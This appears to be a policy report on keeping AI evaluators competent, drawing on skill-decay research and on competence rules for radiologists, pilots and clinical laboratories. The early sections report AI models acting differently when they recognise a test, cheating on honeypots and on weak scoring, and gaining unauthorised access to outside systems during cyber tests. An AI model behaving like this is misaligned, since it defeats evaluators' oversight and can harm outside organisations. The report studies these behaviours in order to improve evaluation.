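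Developers can look inside the model instead. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and had another model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports from Anthropic's documentation that the judging model found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. These figures are not comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, because the method differs. cheema also objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. To find out, an outside body would need access to the model's internals and staff who could interpret them, which few evaluators needed when they mainly asked chatbots questions.

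*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured a change in behaviour using a "honeypot", a test that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated only about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weakness in its scoring. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are about equally dishonest outside obvious traps. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but if it is right, the benchmark was ranking models partly by how well they spot a honeypot.

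Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An evaluator therefore can't correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

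More realistic tests should help, but they need constant work. In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor reported in METR's *Notes* that recent models were getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looked fake. Even expert organisations can disagree about what a good result means. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better in a cybersecurity test because of better training or because they recognised the test.

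### Containment

In cybersecurity tests, evaluators have a model attack practice systems, usually with its normal safeguards switched off, and must make sure it cannot attack anything else. Mistakes in containing weak models had few consequences, because a model that could not break into the practice system was unlikely to break into a real one.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside evaluation partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the open internet. An evaluation body can design cyber tests well enough for a leading developer to use them and still make a dangerous mistake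 in containment.

Anthropic also took until August to find one incident that happened in January. Its first search used AI agents to review about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of tests that had internet access. Anthropic found these tests while collecting material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Evaluators now need to be able to search records on this scale as well as isolate a computer.

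Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but some tests need a real internet connection. In a separate case at the AI Security Institute, evaluators deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both a failure of operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. When a test requires internet access, somebody has to watch the model and stop it in time. METR has since built a basic monitor that can block individual actions, and its staff have published evidence that it works and described the gaps that remain.

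A body designated in 2024 might never have had to show that it could do any of this. Its old containment might also have a perfect record only because no model had been strong enough to test it.

### Where good method carries over

Some people would say that this overstates the importance of change, because a good evaluator knows how to design a fair test and can apply that knowledge to any model. METR's results offer some support for this view. When it replaced its tasks in January, its estimate of how fast horizons had grown since 2019 stayed at one doubling every 196 days. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of treating the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

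The first result is weaker than it looks, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2023, the new tasks reduced the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. Estimates for single models changed much more, falling by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5. ErnestScribbler likewise found that a plausible error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore fairly robust, but an authority usually needs to know whether a particular model has become dangerous, and the evaluator needs current tasks and good elicitation to determine that.

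The argument is strongest for statistics. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models using item-response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams before language models existed. He found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A statistician who had never worked on AI could have learned to do this analysis fairly quickly. Lasting skills do not prevent mistakes, though. In March 2026 METR had to correct an error in its curve-fitting that had affected its published measurements.

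Subject expertise probably lasts well too, although there is little direct evidence. A biologist who knows which steps in growing a virus are difficult does not need to relearn them when a developer releases a new model, though the biologist may forget them without practice. Cybersecurity knowledge ages faster because software changes. Experts can also catch errors that automated tests miss. METR asked software project maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automated checks of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes, using the standards they already applied to human programmers.

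Audit procedure is similar. For its assessment of GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Checking test results against the developer's account should work for any model, but METR expected to need "considerable work" to extend its approach to more capable ones. In the autumn of 2026, it used a broader procedure inside Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Financial auditors would recognise the practice of disclosing such limits, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and choosing between them required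 people who understood how AI research was being done that autumn.

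## How quickly do unused skills fade, and do minimum-activity rules help?

An evaluator's knowledge of statistics, biology or audit procedure can outlast many generations of models, but probably only if the evaluator keeps using it. Psychologists have measured the loss of unused skills for more than a century, and regulators have written minimum-activity rules for radiologists and pilots. Nobody seems to have studied this in AI evaluators, so the evidence comes from other occupations.

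### How fast people forget

The largest analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. Each result compares people's performance on a task at the end of training with their performance after a period of little or no practice. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, while speed and scores that mix speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after about six and a half months for accuracy, 11 for mixed scores and 13 for speed.

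A standard deviation measures how much people's scores differ. After a year of losing 0.08 standard deviations a month, someone who was average when training ended would score lower than about five-sixths of the group did at that point. The faster loss of accuracy is a problem for anyone who oversees evaluators, because a team that is out of practice may make more mistakes but still deliver its reports on time.

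These figures cover only tasks that involve physical movement, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), excluded multiple-choice tests and spoken recitation. An older analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998) included mental tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, and is in some ways more relevant because most of an AI evaluator's work is mental. However, it is much smaller, with 189 data points from 53 articles.

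Tatel reports that Arthur and colleagues found almost no skill loss within a day of training, but a loss of 1.40 standard deviations after more than a year. The loss was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones (1.15 compared with 0.75), and greater for accuracy than for speed (1.02 compared with 0.33). The figure for more than a year is little more than a rough indication, because only 2% of the data points, or about four, came from gaps that long, and half came from gaps of a week or less.

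Wang's analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found that people lost more when the gap was longer and the task was more mentally demanding. Its estimates were lower, at 0.71 standard deviations after three to six months, and it had no data on longer gaps. People lost less on complex tasks with many separate steps (0.26 standard deviations on average) than on tasks with few steps (0.50), possibly because they have to learn complex tasks more thoroughly.

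These findings conflict when applied to frontier model testing, which is both complex and mentally demanding. They suggest that a team that has run no biology tests for six months should practise before it runs another, but they don't support a precise expiry date for an evaluator's skills.

The early experiments gave more encouraging results on relearning. People usually could not match their old performance at first, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. In one experiment, a researcher learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested himself again after 25 years and after 50. An evaluator returning after a long break may therefore need a refresher course rather than complete retraining, although the course would also have to cover whatever had changed in the meantime.

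Letting people decide for themselves whether they need a refresher would be risky. Arthur and colleagues suspected that accuracy fades faster than speed because learners reach their best accuracy early in training and wrongly conclude that they have mastered the task. However, among military doctors returning from deployment, those who had rarely performed a procedure tended to be less confident about it, which suggests that people have some idea of which skills have faded.

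### When key people leave

Unused skills fade over months, but an organisation can lose them in a day if a key person resigns. Some of the best evidence on such losses comes from *Superstar Extinction* (2010), in which Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly or while still active. After the deaths, the collaborators' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

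These collaborators had kept their own skills, and most worked in other laboratories, so the loss inside a small team could well be larger. But an evaluation body can hire replacements, and a former colleague who has joined a developer might still answer questions if the new employer allows it.

A minimum-activity rule detects the loss of experienced staff only if it counts each person's work. Suppose a body must complete four evaluations every two years. It completes six, and then the people who led five of them leave. The body still meets the rule, even though its remaining staff led only one of the six. US mammography rules avoid this problem by requiring each person to have recent experience. Clinics must also keep former staff's training and experience records for at least two years after they leave, and inspectors can examine those records.

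### Minimums for radiologists and pilots

Doctors who interpret mammograms (breast X-rays) in the United States must meet federal minimums for how many they read. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards*, a doctor must first read 240 examinations under supervision within six months. Two years after qualifying, the doctor must have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months, an average of 40 a month. Inspectors check this at the clinic each year.

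A doctor who falls short must stop reading independently until they have read, under supervision, either 240 examinations or enough to bring their total up to 960, whichever is less. Someone who has read 900 needs only 60 more, and someone who has read 300 needs 240, even though that brings their total to only 540. The doctor must do this reading within the six months before returning to independent work.

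The rule allows doctors to count examinations that a colleague also reads, which helps a doctor in a quiet clinic stay in practice without more patients. Doctors must also complete 15 units of continuing education in mammography every three years, and anyone using a new type of mammography needs eight hours of training in it first.

Regulators may have chosen to count the mammograms a doctor had read because inspectors could not easily measure how well the doctor read them. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the permanent rules, it acknowledged that no "continuing competency test for mammography interpretation" existed (Federal Register, 1996).

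Pilots have much smaller minimums over much shorter periods. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recent flight experience* requires a pilot carrying passengers to have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, in the same category and class of aircraft. Landings in an aeroplane do not count towards carrying passengers in a helicopter, and daytime landings do not count towards carrying them at night. A pilot who no longer meets the minimum can requalify by making the take-offs and landings without passengers or in an approved simulator at a certified training centre.

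A separate rule for flying on instruments, for example in cloud, requires the pilot to have completed six instrument approaches and some holding and tracking tasks in the previous six months. A pilot whose experience lapses has six months to catch up by practising. After that, the pilot must pass a proficiency check with an examiner, an instructor or another authorised person.

Airline pilots face a stricter test after a lapse. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification*, a check pilot must watch them make three take-offs and landings, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot must then certify that they are proficient, and can require more manoeuvres first. Pilots can do all of this in an advanced simulator, but must operate it as if in normal flight, without skipping to another part of the journey.

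| Who | Minimum recent work | What happens after a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who reads mammograms | 960 examinations in 24 months | 240 supervised examinations or the shortfall, whichever is less |
| Technologist who takes mammograms | 200 examinations in 24 months | 25 supervised examinations |
| Physicist who checks the equipment | Two clinics and six machines in 24 months | Supervised checks to make up the shortfall |
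| Pilot carrying passengers | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Practice without passengers or in an approved simulator |
| Pilot flying on instruments | Six approaches, plus other tasks, in six months | Practice for up to six months, then a proficiency check |
| Airline pilot | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Take-offs and landings with a check pilot, including a simulated engine failure |

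Nearly everyone in the table can return by doing a modest amount of work, often under supervision. This fits the evidence that people relearn skills faster than they first learned them. Allowing this also makes the rules easier to enforce, since an inspector who finds a shortfall can send someone for a few weeks of supervised work without ending their career.

### Watching people work

American clinical laboratories take a more direct approach, which is to check each employee's work. For complex tests, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a laboratory to evaluate staff at least twice in the first year in which they test patients' samples, and at least once a year after that. The evaluation must include at least six procedures:

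- watching the employee test patients' samples
- monitoring how the employee records and reports results
- reviewing worksheets, quality-control records and proficiency test results
- watching the employee maintain and check instruments
- giving the employee samples that the laboratory has already analysed, blind samples or outside proficiency test samples
- assessing how the employee solves problems

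An employee could pass the annual evaluation after doing very little testing, or fail it after doing thousands of tests badly. If the laboratory changes its method or instruments, it must re-evaluate the employee with the new ones before they report any patient's result, even if their last annual evaluation was a week ago.

This trigger would be useful but not sufficient for AI evaluation. When METR replaced its old evaluation software with Inspect, one model's measured time horizon fell by about a third. Under a rule like the laboratories', METR would have had to check that its staff could use Inspect properly before publishing results from it. But a new AI model is more like a new kind of sample than a new instrument, so if an authority copied the rule word for word, an evaluation body could test far more capable models with its old software without triggering a new check.

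The laboratory carries out these checks itself, so their quality depends on its supervisors. In 2013, CLN, a publication for laboratory professionals, reported that inspectors were finding laboratories that had not followed the rules properly, out of confusion rather than negligence. An AI evaluation body with a dozen employees could have a more basic problem, because it might have no one else on staff who is able to judge its cyber specialist.

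### What accreditors do about idle bodies

The rules for doctors, pilots and laboratory staff apply to individuals. Accreditation bodies also have to decide what to do when a whole laboratory or certifier stops doing some of the work it is accredited for. Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS (2020), has a policy on this for testing, calibration, inspection and certification. The policy was still in force when UKAS (2026) updated its list of publications in July.

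UKAS assesses every activity on a body's scope at least once in each four-year cycle. If the body has no real work for the assessors to watch, they can wait until the following year. If there is still none later in the cycle, the body has to carry out "mock" work realistic enough for them to judge its competence. The assessors pay particular attention to whether staff have kept their skills up to date, whether the equipment is available, and whether the body uses suitable quality checks, such as proficiency tests.

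When a body has not used an activity for a whole four-year cycle, UKAS discusses with the body's managers whether accreditation for it is worth the cost. After two unused cycles, UKAS expects to withdraw that accreditation. A body can therefore stay accredited for an activity for about eight years without doing any real work in it, as long as it performs well enough on mock work once per cycle.

This seems reasonable for a rarely needed test, such as one for an unusual building material, because the method may hardly change in eight years. It would be far too slow for AI. Eight years before the end of 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2. Mock work is still useful because it lets an accreditation body examine an idle body's competence instead of inferring incompetence from a lack of customers.

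A scheme that relies on outside reviewers can go largely unused, as the FDA's did. The agency accredits private organisations to review applications to sell certain medical devices, in which manufacturers argue that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to FDAnews' *FDA Reports Underused Third Party Review Program for 510(k)s* (2018), only one of the seven accredited organisations had completed at least five reviews almost two decades after the programme began.

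The agency has promised to publish performance figures, such as the average time a review takes, but only for organisations that have completed at least five reviews. Averages based on fewer reviews would mean very little. However, manufacturers won't see these figures for the organisations with the least practice.

The FDA's *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status* lists the legal grounds for suspending or withdrawing a reviewer's accreditation: substantially failing to comply with the law, threatening public health or acting inconsistently with the law's purposes. Inactivity is not one of them, and the page lists only one withdrawal, in 2021. An AI authority that wanted to act against an inactive evaluator would be wise to obtain a clear power to do so.

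California's voluntary scheme under SB 813 could produce a similar list of mostly idle organisations. If each organisation reported how many evaluations it had completed in each field, and when it completed the last one, developers could at least see which organisations were inactive, even if the authority set no minimum.

### Does doing more work make people more accurate?

A minimum-activity rule makes sense if people who do more work get better results, and some evidence from medicine suggests they do. Tatel cites research in which hospitals that performed a procedure more often tended to provide better care during it. Tatel also cites a study that found a correlation of 0.60 between doctors' skill at procedures and how often they had performed them. But good hospitals attract more patients, and skilled doctors may get more of the difficult cases, so practice may not fully explain these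 results.

Mammography is a better test because researchers can compare a radiologist's readings with later cancer diagnoses. *Accuracy of Screening Mammography Interpretation by Characteristics of Radiologists* (Barlow, Chi and colleagues, 2004) made this comparison for 124 radiologists and 469,512 screening mammograms. Radiologists who read more than 1,000 mammograms a year detected a larger share of the cancers than those who read fewer, but they also raised more false alarms. They seem to have been more willing to call a mammogram suspicious. After adjusting for this difference, the researchers found no link between accuracy and the number of mammograms a radiologist read each year.

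Buist, Anderson and colleagues reached a somewhat different result in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States* (2011), which covered 120 radiologists and 783,965 mammograms. Radiologists who read more mammograms each year detected about the same share of cancers as their colleagues but raised fewer false alarms. The researchers suggested that raising the minimum annual volume could reduce unnecessary follow-up tests without causing more cancers to be missed.

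Both studies suggest that volume is a weak guide to accuracy, but they provide little evidence on whether the existing minimum works. Federal law already required radiologists to read an average of 480 mammograms a year, so the studies included few who read less than that. Accuracy could differ greatly between radiologists who read 50 mammograms a year and those who read 480, even if it differs little between those who read 1,000 and those who read 2,000. The case for the exact minimum of 960 in two years is therefore weak, though there is a much stronger case for requiring some recent practice.

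Buist and colleagues also found that radiologists who spent more of their time on screening, and less on examining women with symptoms or suspicious results, detected a smaller share of cancers. This may be because a radiologist who follows up a suspicious mammogram often learns whether the first reading was right, while one who reads screening images all day may not. If so, a team that never found out what it had missed would learn much less from ten AI evaluations than a team that did.

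### A minimum for AI evaluators

An evaluation body can't increase its activity as easily as a mammography clinic, which can usually find another patient. It depends on developers releasing new frontier models, and it may need a developer's permission to test one properly. Suppose developers release 15 major models in a year and each goes to three outside bodies for testing before release, making 45 evaluations. If an authority required each body to do five a year, at most nine could qualify, and fewer would if developers kept returning to the same three or four. A specialist in biological risks might struggle to reach the minimum even if it was the best in the world at its work.

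Even an organisation as active as METR does not fully evaluate every release. A high minimum number of evaluations could push bodies towards shorter, easier ones, because a six-week evaluation would count the same as a six-day one.

A minimum-activity rule would also give developers power over the evaluators. A developer that disliked a critical report could stop hiring the body that wrote it, and if a few others did the same, the body would fall below the minimum and lose its designation. This problem hardly exists in mammography, because patients do not choose a radiologist for being lenient.

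The obvious substitute is practice on released models. A body could run its full set of tests on one, write a report and have an assessor review the work. It would not need a contract with the developer, and with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, it could also practise examining the models' internal activity. The AI Security Institute estimates that two light automated rounds a year would take a team two to four weeks. Most organisations could afford this, although a small one might need a grant because nobody would be paying for the result.

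Both UKAS and the aviation rules allow substitutes of this kind. The pilots' approach suits AI particularly well because it requires very little work, but that work must be recent and of the right type. A comparable rule might require each person who leads cyber tests to have completed a full cyber evaluation of a current model in the past six months, whether for a client or for practice. Anyone who had not could lead tests again after working on one evaluation under someone who had. Six months is a guess based on how fast models change and on loosely relevant evidence about physical skills.

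The most serious weakness of practice on released models is that the results may already be public. Developers and other evaluators often publish scores when a model comes out, so a team whose first score looks too low can keep adjusting its tools until its score matches the published ones. With a new model, the team has no published scores to compare against and can't tell when to stop adjusting. An assessor can reduce this problem by choosing a model on the day of its release and collecting the team's results before others appear, but the team must be able to start at short notice.

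Publicly available models may also be unsuitable for practice. Before a release, evaluators sometimes receive a version without safeguards, whereas the public version may refuse the most dangerous tasks. Open-weight models are easier to modify, but the best of them are usually some months behind the strongest closed models, and practice on weaker models is a poor test of a team's containment measures. Developers could help by giving designated bodies supervised access to unrestricted versions of their released models.

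Practice is even less realistic for audits. A body can rehearse its interview questions, but without access to a company, it cannot practise finding out who there can copy a model. The closest equivalent to a supervised return would be joining another body's audit as a junior team member. The developer would have to agree to admit an extra person, and might reasonably worry about confidentiality.

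A record of practice evaluations, like the count of 960 mammograms, would show only that people had done the work, not how well they had done it. A team could run the same flawed cyber test every six months and still comply with the rule. Someone would have to give the team a proficiency test to find the flaw.

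## How do laboratories' proficiency tests work, and what do they prove?

A proficiency test checks whether a laboratory gets the right answer, which a count of completed jobs cannot show. In 1946, volunteer laboratories in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware ran blood tests on 12 samples, and most of their results were unsatisfactory. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) says this prompted the College of American Pathologists to start the first voluntary testing programme. Organisers have since worked out most of how to run these tests, but they know much less about whether a laboratory that does well in a test also does well in its ordinary work.

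### One round, step by step

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry has a detailed guide to running these tests, by Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the Proficiency Testing of Analytical Chemistry Laboratories*. Suppose an organiser wants to test how well 30 laboratories measure lead in drinking water. A round would go like this:

1. The organiser prepares one large batch of water containing lead, checks that it is evenly mixed and stable, and sends a bottle to each laboratory.
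2. The laboratories analyse the water with their usual methods and report by a deadline. They cannot correct a result afterwards, because calculating and reporting it are part of the test.
3. The organiser settles on an "assigned value", its best estimate of the right answer, and keeps it secret until the deadline has passed.
4. The organiser turns each result into a score and sends every laboratory its own score and a chart of all the results.
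5. Laboratories with poor scores look for the cause, with advice from the organiser if they want it.

Organisers normally run between two and ten rounds a year. The usual score is the z-score:

z = (x − X)/σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value, and σ is a standard deviation that the organiser chooses in advance. It represents the amount of error that people who use the results can tolerate. If X is 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 1, three laboratories might score as follows:

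| Laboratory | Result | z-score | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8 | 0.8 | Satisfactory |
| B | 12.4 | 2.4 | Questionable |
| C | 6.6 | −3.4 | Unsatisfactory; find the cause |

The limits of 2 and 3 come from the normal distribution. A laboratory with no bias, whose errors have a standard deviation of exactly σ, will score between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time and beyond 3 in either direction about 0.3% of the time. Laboratory B may have been unlucky, but a similar score in the next round would be cause for concern. Laboratory C almost certainly has a problem.

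Some organisers set σ equal to the standard deviation of the participants' own results. Thompson and colleagues advise against this, because about 95% of participants will then pass each round, however poor their results are. If the 30 laboratories were so inconsistent that their results had a standard deviation of 4, laboratory C would score −0.85 and have no reason to investigate.

A score does not identify the cause of an error. Around 1980, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) sent trained staff to laboratories that had done badly in its quarterly postal tests. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes how the visitors reviewed each laboratory's procedures, used carefully checked samples to trace the errors, and helped correct them.

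### Where the right answer comes from

An organiser can determine the assigned value without relying on participants' results. It might add a known amount of lead to pure water, buy a material with a certified lead content, or pay a reference laboratory to measure the batch carefully. But participants may recognise a certified material and look up its value, and a substance added to a solid sample can be easier to extract than one that occurs there naturally. Reference measurements can also be too expensive for a testing programme.

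The more common choice is the participants' consensus, usually the median or an average that gives less weight to extreme results. It costs almost nothing, and Thompson and colleagues report that, in long experience, it is usually very close to reliable reference values. It fails when most participants share an error. Suppose the true value is 10 micrograms and 16 out of 20 laboratories use a test kit that reads 3.5 micrograms too high. The median will be close to 13.5, so laboratories with the faulty kit will score about zero. A laboratory that correctly reports 10 will score about −3.5 and start looking for an error in its own work.

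Thompson and colleagues consider this rare, except in small groups that all use the same method. More often, the results fall into two or more clusters. They recommend that the organiser give no scores for that round if it has no independent way to tell which cluster is right. In American clinical testing, by contrast, all participants pass with 100% if they do not reach a consensus on the samples, according to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, a guide for laboratory staff.

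Clinical programmes also often compare a laboratory only with others that use the same instrument and method. This is convenient because processed test samples can affect instruments differently from fresh blood, but it hides any bias in the instrument. Peterson and colleagues give the examples of LDL cholesterol and haemoglobin A1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), for which some methods differ systematically from the reference method. A laboratory using one of these methods can agree closely with its peers and still give doctors misleading numbers.

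A consensus also needs enough participants. If four laboratories' results have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard error of σ/2, which is too large for a fair score. Thompson and colleagues see problems below about 15 participants, and Peterson and colleagues want at least 20. AI has only a handful of evaluation bodies, and some of them share software, so their consensus would be a poor guide to the right answer.

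### The American rules for clinical laboratories

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) made proficiency tests compulsory for all American laboratories that perform certain medical tests. Outside organisations approved by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) run the tests, and CMS enforces the rules. In bacteriology, for example, *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires at least three testing events a year with at least five samples each. Most other fields follow the same pattern.

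The pass mark is usually 80%, or four acceptable results out of five. It is 100% for typing blood groups, checking whether a donor's blood is compatible with the patient's, and detecting unexpected antibodies, because one mistake in these could kill someone. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests* also gives a zero to any laboratory that misses an event or reports late. A laboratory that has stopped testing patients can ask to be excused, but only if it gives notice in time and took part in the previous two events. This means it can't be excused twice in a row, which also limits how long it can stay dormant.

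After one failed event, a laboratory must train its staff, get the technical help it needs to correct the problem, and keep a record for two years. Failing two events in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful" performance and can lead to sanctions. The first time this happens, CMS may order training or technical assistance instead. ACHC's *Mandatory Citations*, a guide from an accreditation organisation, lists three exceptions: patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has not provided satisfactory evidence of corrective steps, or it has a poor compliance history.

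CMS can suspend or limit the laboratory's certificate, or stop paying it for tests on patients in the public Medicare and Medicaid programmes. Under the rules in *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, the laboratory must do well in two consecutive events before CMS will consider reinstating it. With three events a year, this could take up to eight months, although one event can take place on site. New York runs its own programme, and the state's Wadsworth Center sends a laboratory that fails either a two-week notice or an order to stop testing, depending on the laboratory's record, the danger to patients and the root cause of the failure.

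These rules may be slow to catch a mediocre laboratory. One that gets one sample in five wrong, at random, will still pass about 74% of events and has only about a 17% chance of failing at least two of the three events in a given year. Real errors often have a common cause, such as a badly calibrated instrument, which can spoil all five samples at once. The rules should catch such faults much sooner than random errors.

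### What changed in 2025

CLIA requires proficiency tests only for the substances and procedures on an official list, which dated from 1992. By 2005, the College of American Pathologists was monitoring 423 graded tests, of which only 97 were on the list. Peterson and colleagues noted that the list omitted troponin, an important sign of a heart attack, but still included an enzyme test that doctors no longer used routinely. Laboratories had to check the accuracy of unlisted tests at least twice a year, but did not have to use an outside proficiency test.

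CMS published a revised rule in the Federal Register (2022), and laboratories have had to follow it since 1 January 2025. According to the State Hygienic Laboratory at The University of Iowa (2024), the rule added 29 items to the list, removed five and changed how organisers grade the results. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, called it the first significant update since 1992. The list was hard to change because it was written into a regulation. The organisers had moved faster because they were free to offer tests for unlisted substances, and many laboratories bought them.

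The rule also set new limits for acceptable results. For haemoglobin A1c, a laboratory must now come within 8% of the target, but the College of American Pathologists (CAP) requires the laboratories it accredits to come within 6% if they use its more rigorous, accuracy-based test. If the target is 7.0, a laboratory that reports 7.5 meets the federal limit but not CAP's. A pass rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which limits were applied.

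### Testing individuals

Most CLIA tests give one score to the whole laboratory, which may have asked its best analyst to do the work. The exception is cytology, where specialists examine cervical cells (Pap smears) for signs of cancer. Everyone who reads these slides must take a test at least once a year and score at least 90%.

| Stage | Test | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 10 slides in up to two hours | Retest within 45 days |
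| Second test | 10 slides in up to two hours | Training, and someone re-examines every slide the person reads until they pass |
| Third test | 20 slides in up to four hours | The person stops reading slides until they have completed 35 hours of education and passed another 20-slide test |

If the laboratory does not arrange the tests or take these steps, CMS can stop it from doing this work. The restrictions on the individual increase gradually. From the second failure onwards, a colleague checks the slides, which gives patients some protection.

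The test's weakness is its small number of slides. Suppose each slide counts as either right or wrong. Someone who reads 95% of slides correctly will fail the first test by chance about one time in 12. Someone who reads only 85% correctly will pass it more than half the time. If training makes no difference, that person has only about a one in eight chance of failing all three tests. The 20-slide test separates good and bad readers better, but not by much. Testing everyone on hundreds of slides would be more accurate, but it would take up weeks of their working time.

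### Do better scores mean better work?

Laboratories generally do better in proficiency tests the longer they take part. A 1998 study cited by Peterson and colleagues found that hospital and independent laboratories achieved satisfactory results in 97% of testing events, compared with 91% for other sites, such as doctors' offices. All types of laboratory improved over the following decade. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* also found better results in later rounds among 150 laboratories, although a minority made most of the errors. The laboratories did worse when the signs of disease were subtle or complex.

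*The Quality of Proficiency Testing* (Westgard, 2008) quotes a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. The share of all laboratories with no proficiency test failures rose from about 88% in 1998 to 93% in 2003. But among laboratories inspected by the College of American Pathologists, which are mostly in hospitals, the share with failures rose from 4.1% in 1999 to 6.8% in 2003.

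Part of the improvement may have come from weak laboratories leaving the programme. CLIA exempts ("waives") simple tests from its proficiency testing rules, and the number of laboratories doing only these tests and basic microscopy grew by tens of thousands in the same period. A doctor's office that kept failing could switch to waived tests and would no longer count in the statistics. Patients might be no safer, because someone can still misread a simple test, and nobody outside the laboratory routinely checks.

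Laboratories also get used to the samples and report forms, which raises scores without helping patients. But some find and correct real faults, which should also improve results for patients. In a study by the College of American Pathologists, laboratory directors investigated repeated unacceptable results. Half of the investigations found and corrected a technical problem, such as one with instruments or methods, and directors blamed the test's format or materials for only 4.4% of the failures.

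When Peterson and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2008, they found no study that unequivocally showed that taking part in proficiency tests reduces errors in routine work. They called the link between test scores and routine performance a largely untested assumption, and recommended following the same laboratories for years to compare their test scores with their errors on patients' samples. This would be difficult because a laboratory usually doesn't know the right answer for a patient's sample, which is why proficiency tests exist.

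### Special treatment and cheating

Proficiency test results may not reflect a laboratory's routine work if it treats test samples differently from others. Before CLIA, some laboratories gave test samples to their most experienced analyst, or analysed them several times and reported the average. Averaging can make an imprecise laboratory look like a good one. Suppose a laboratory has no bias, but its random errors are twice as large as they should be. If it analyses each test sample once, about 32% of its z-scores will fall outside the limits of −2 and 2. If it analyses each sample four times and reports the average, only about 5% will, the same as for a good laboratory, even though its customers still get the results of a single analysis.

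CLIA rules require laboratories to treat test samples like patients' samples, but some laboratories may still give them special treatment. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a 2025 paper on veterinary laboratories, mentions anecdotal evidence that some laboratories suspend other work and recalibrate their instruments when test samples arrive. Some special treatment may be unintentional, because the samples come in unusual containers and the laboratory often has to flag them in its computer system to avoid creating a patient record. Thompson and colleagues think the pressure to score well has grown because laboratories use their scores to impress customers and accreditation assessors. They think organisers mostly cannot detect or prevent special treatment.

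Before CLIA, some laboratories compared their answers with one another before submitting them. eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* now forbid laboratories from sending their proficiency test samples to another laboratory for analyses they are certified to do themselves. If a laboratory does this intentionally, CMS may revoke its certificate for at least a year, a harsher penalty than for failing the test. According to CDC's *CLIA Proficiency Testing Final Rule*, the ban also covers waived tests.

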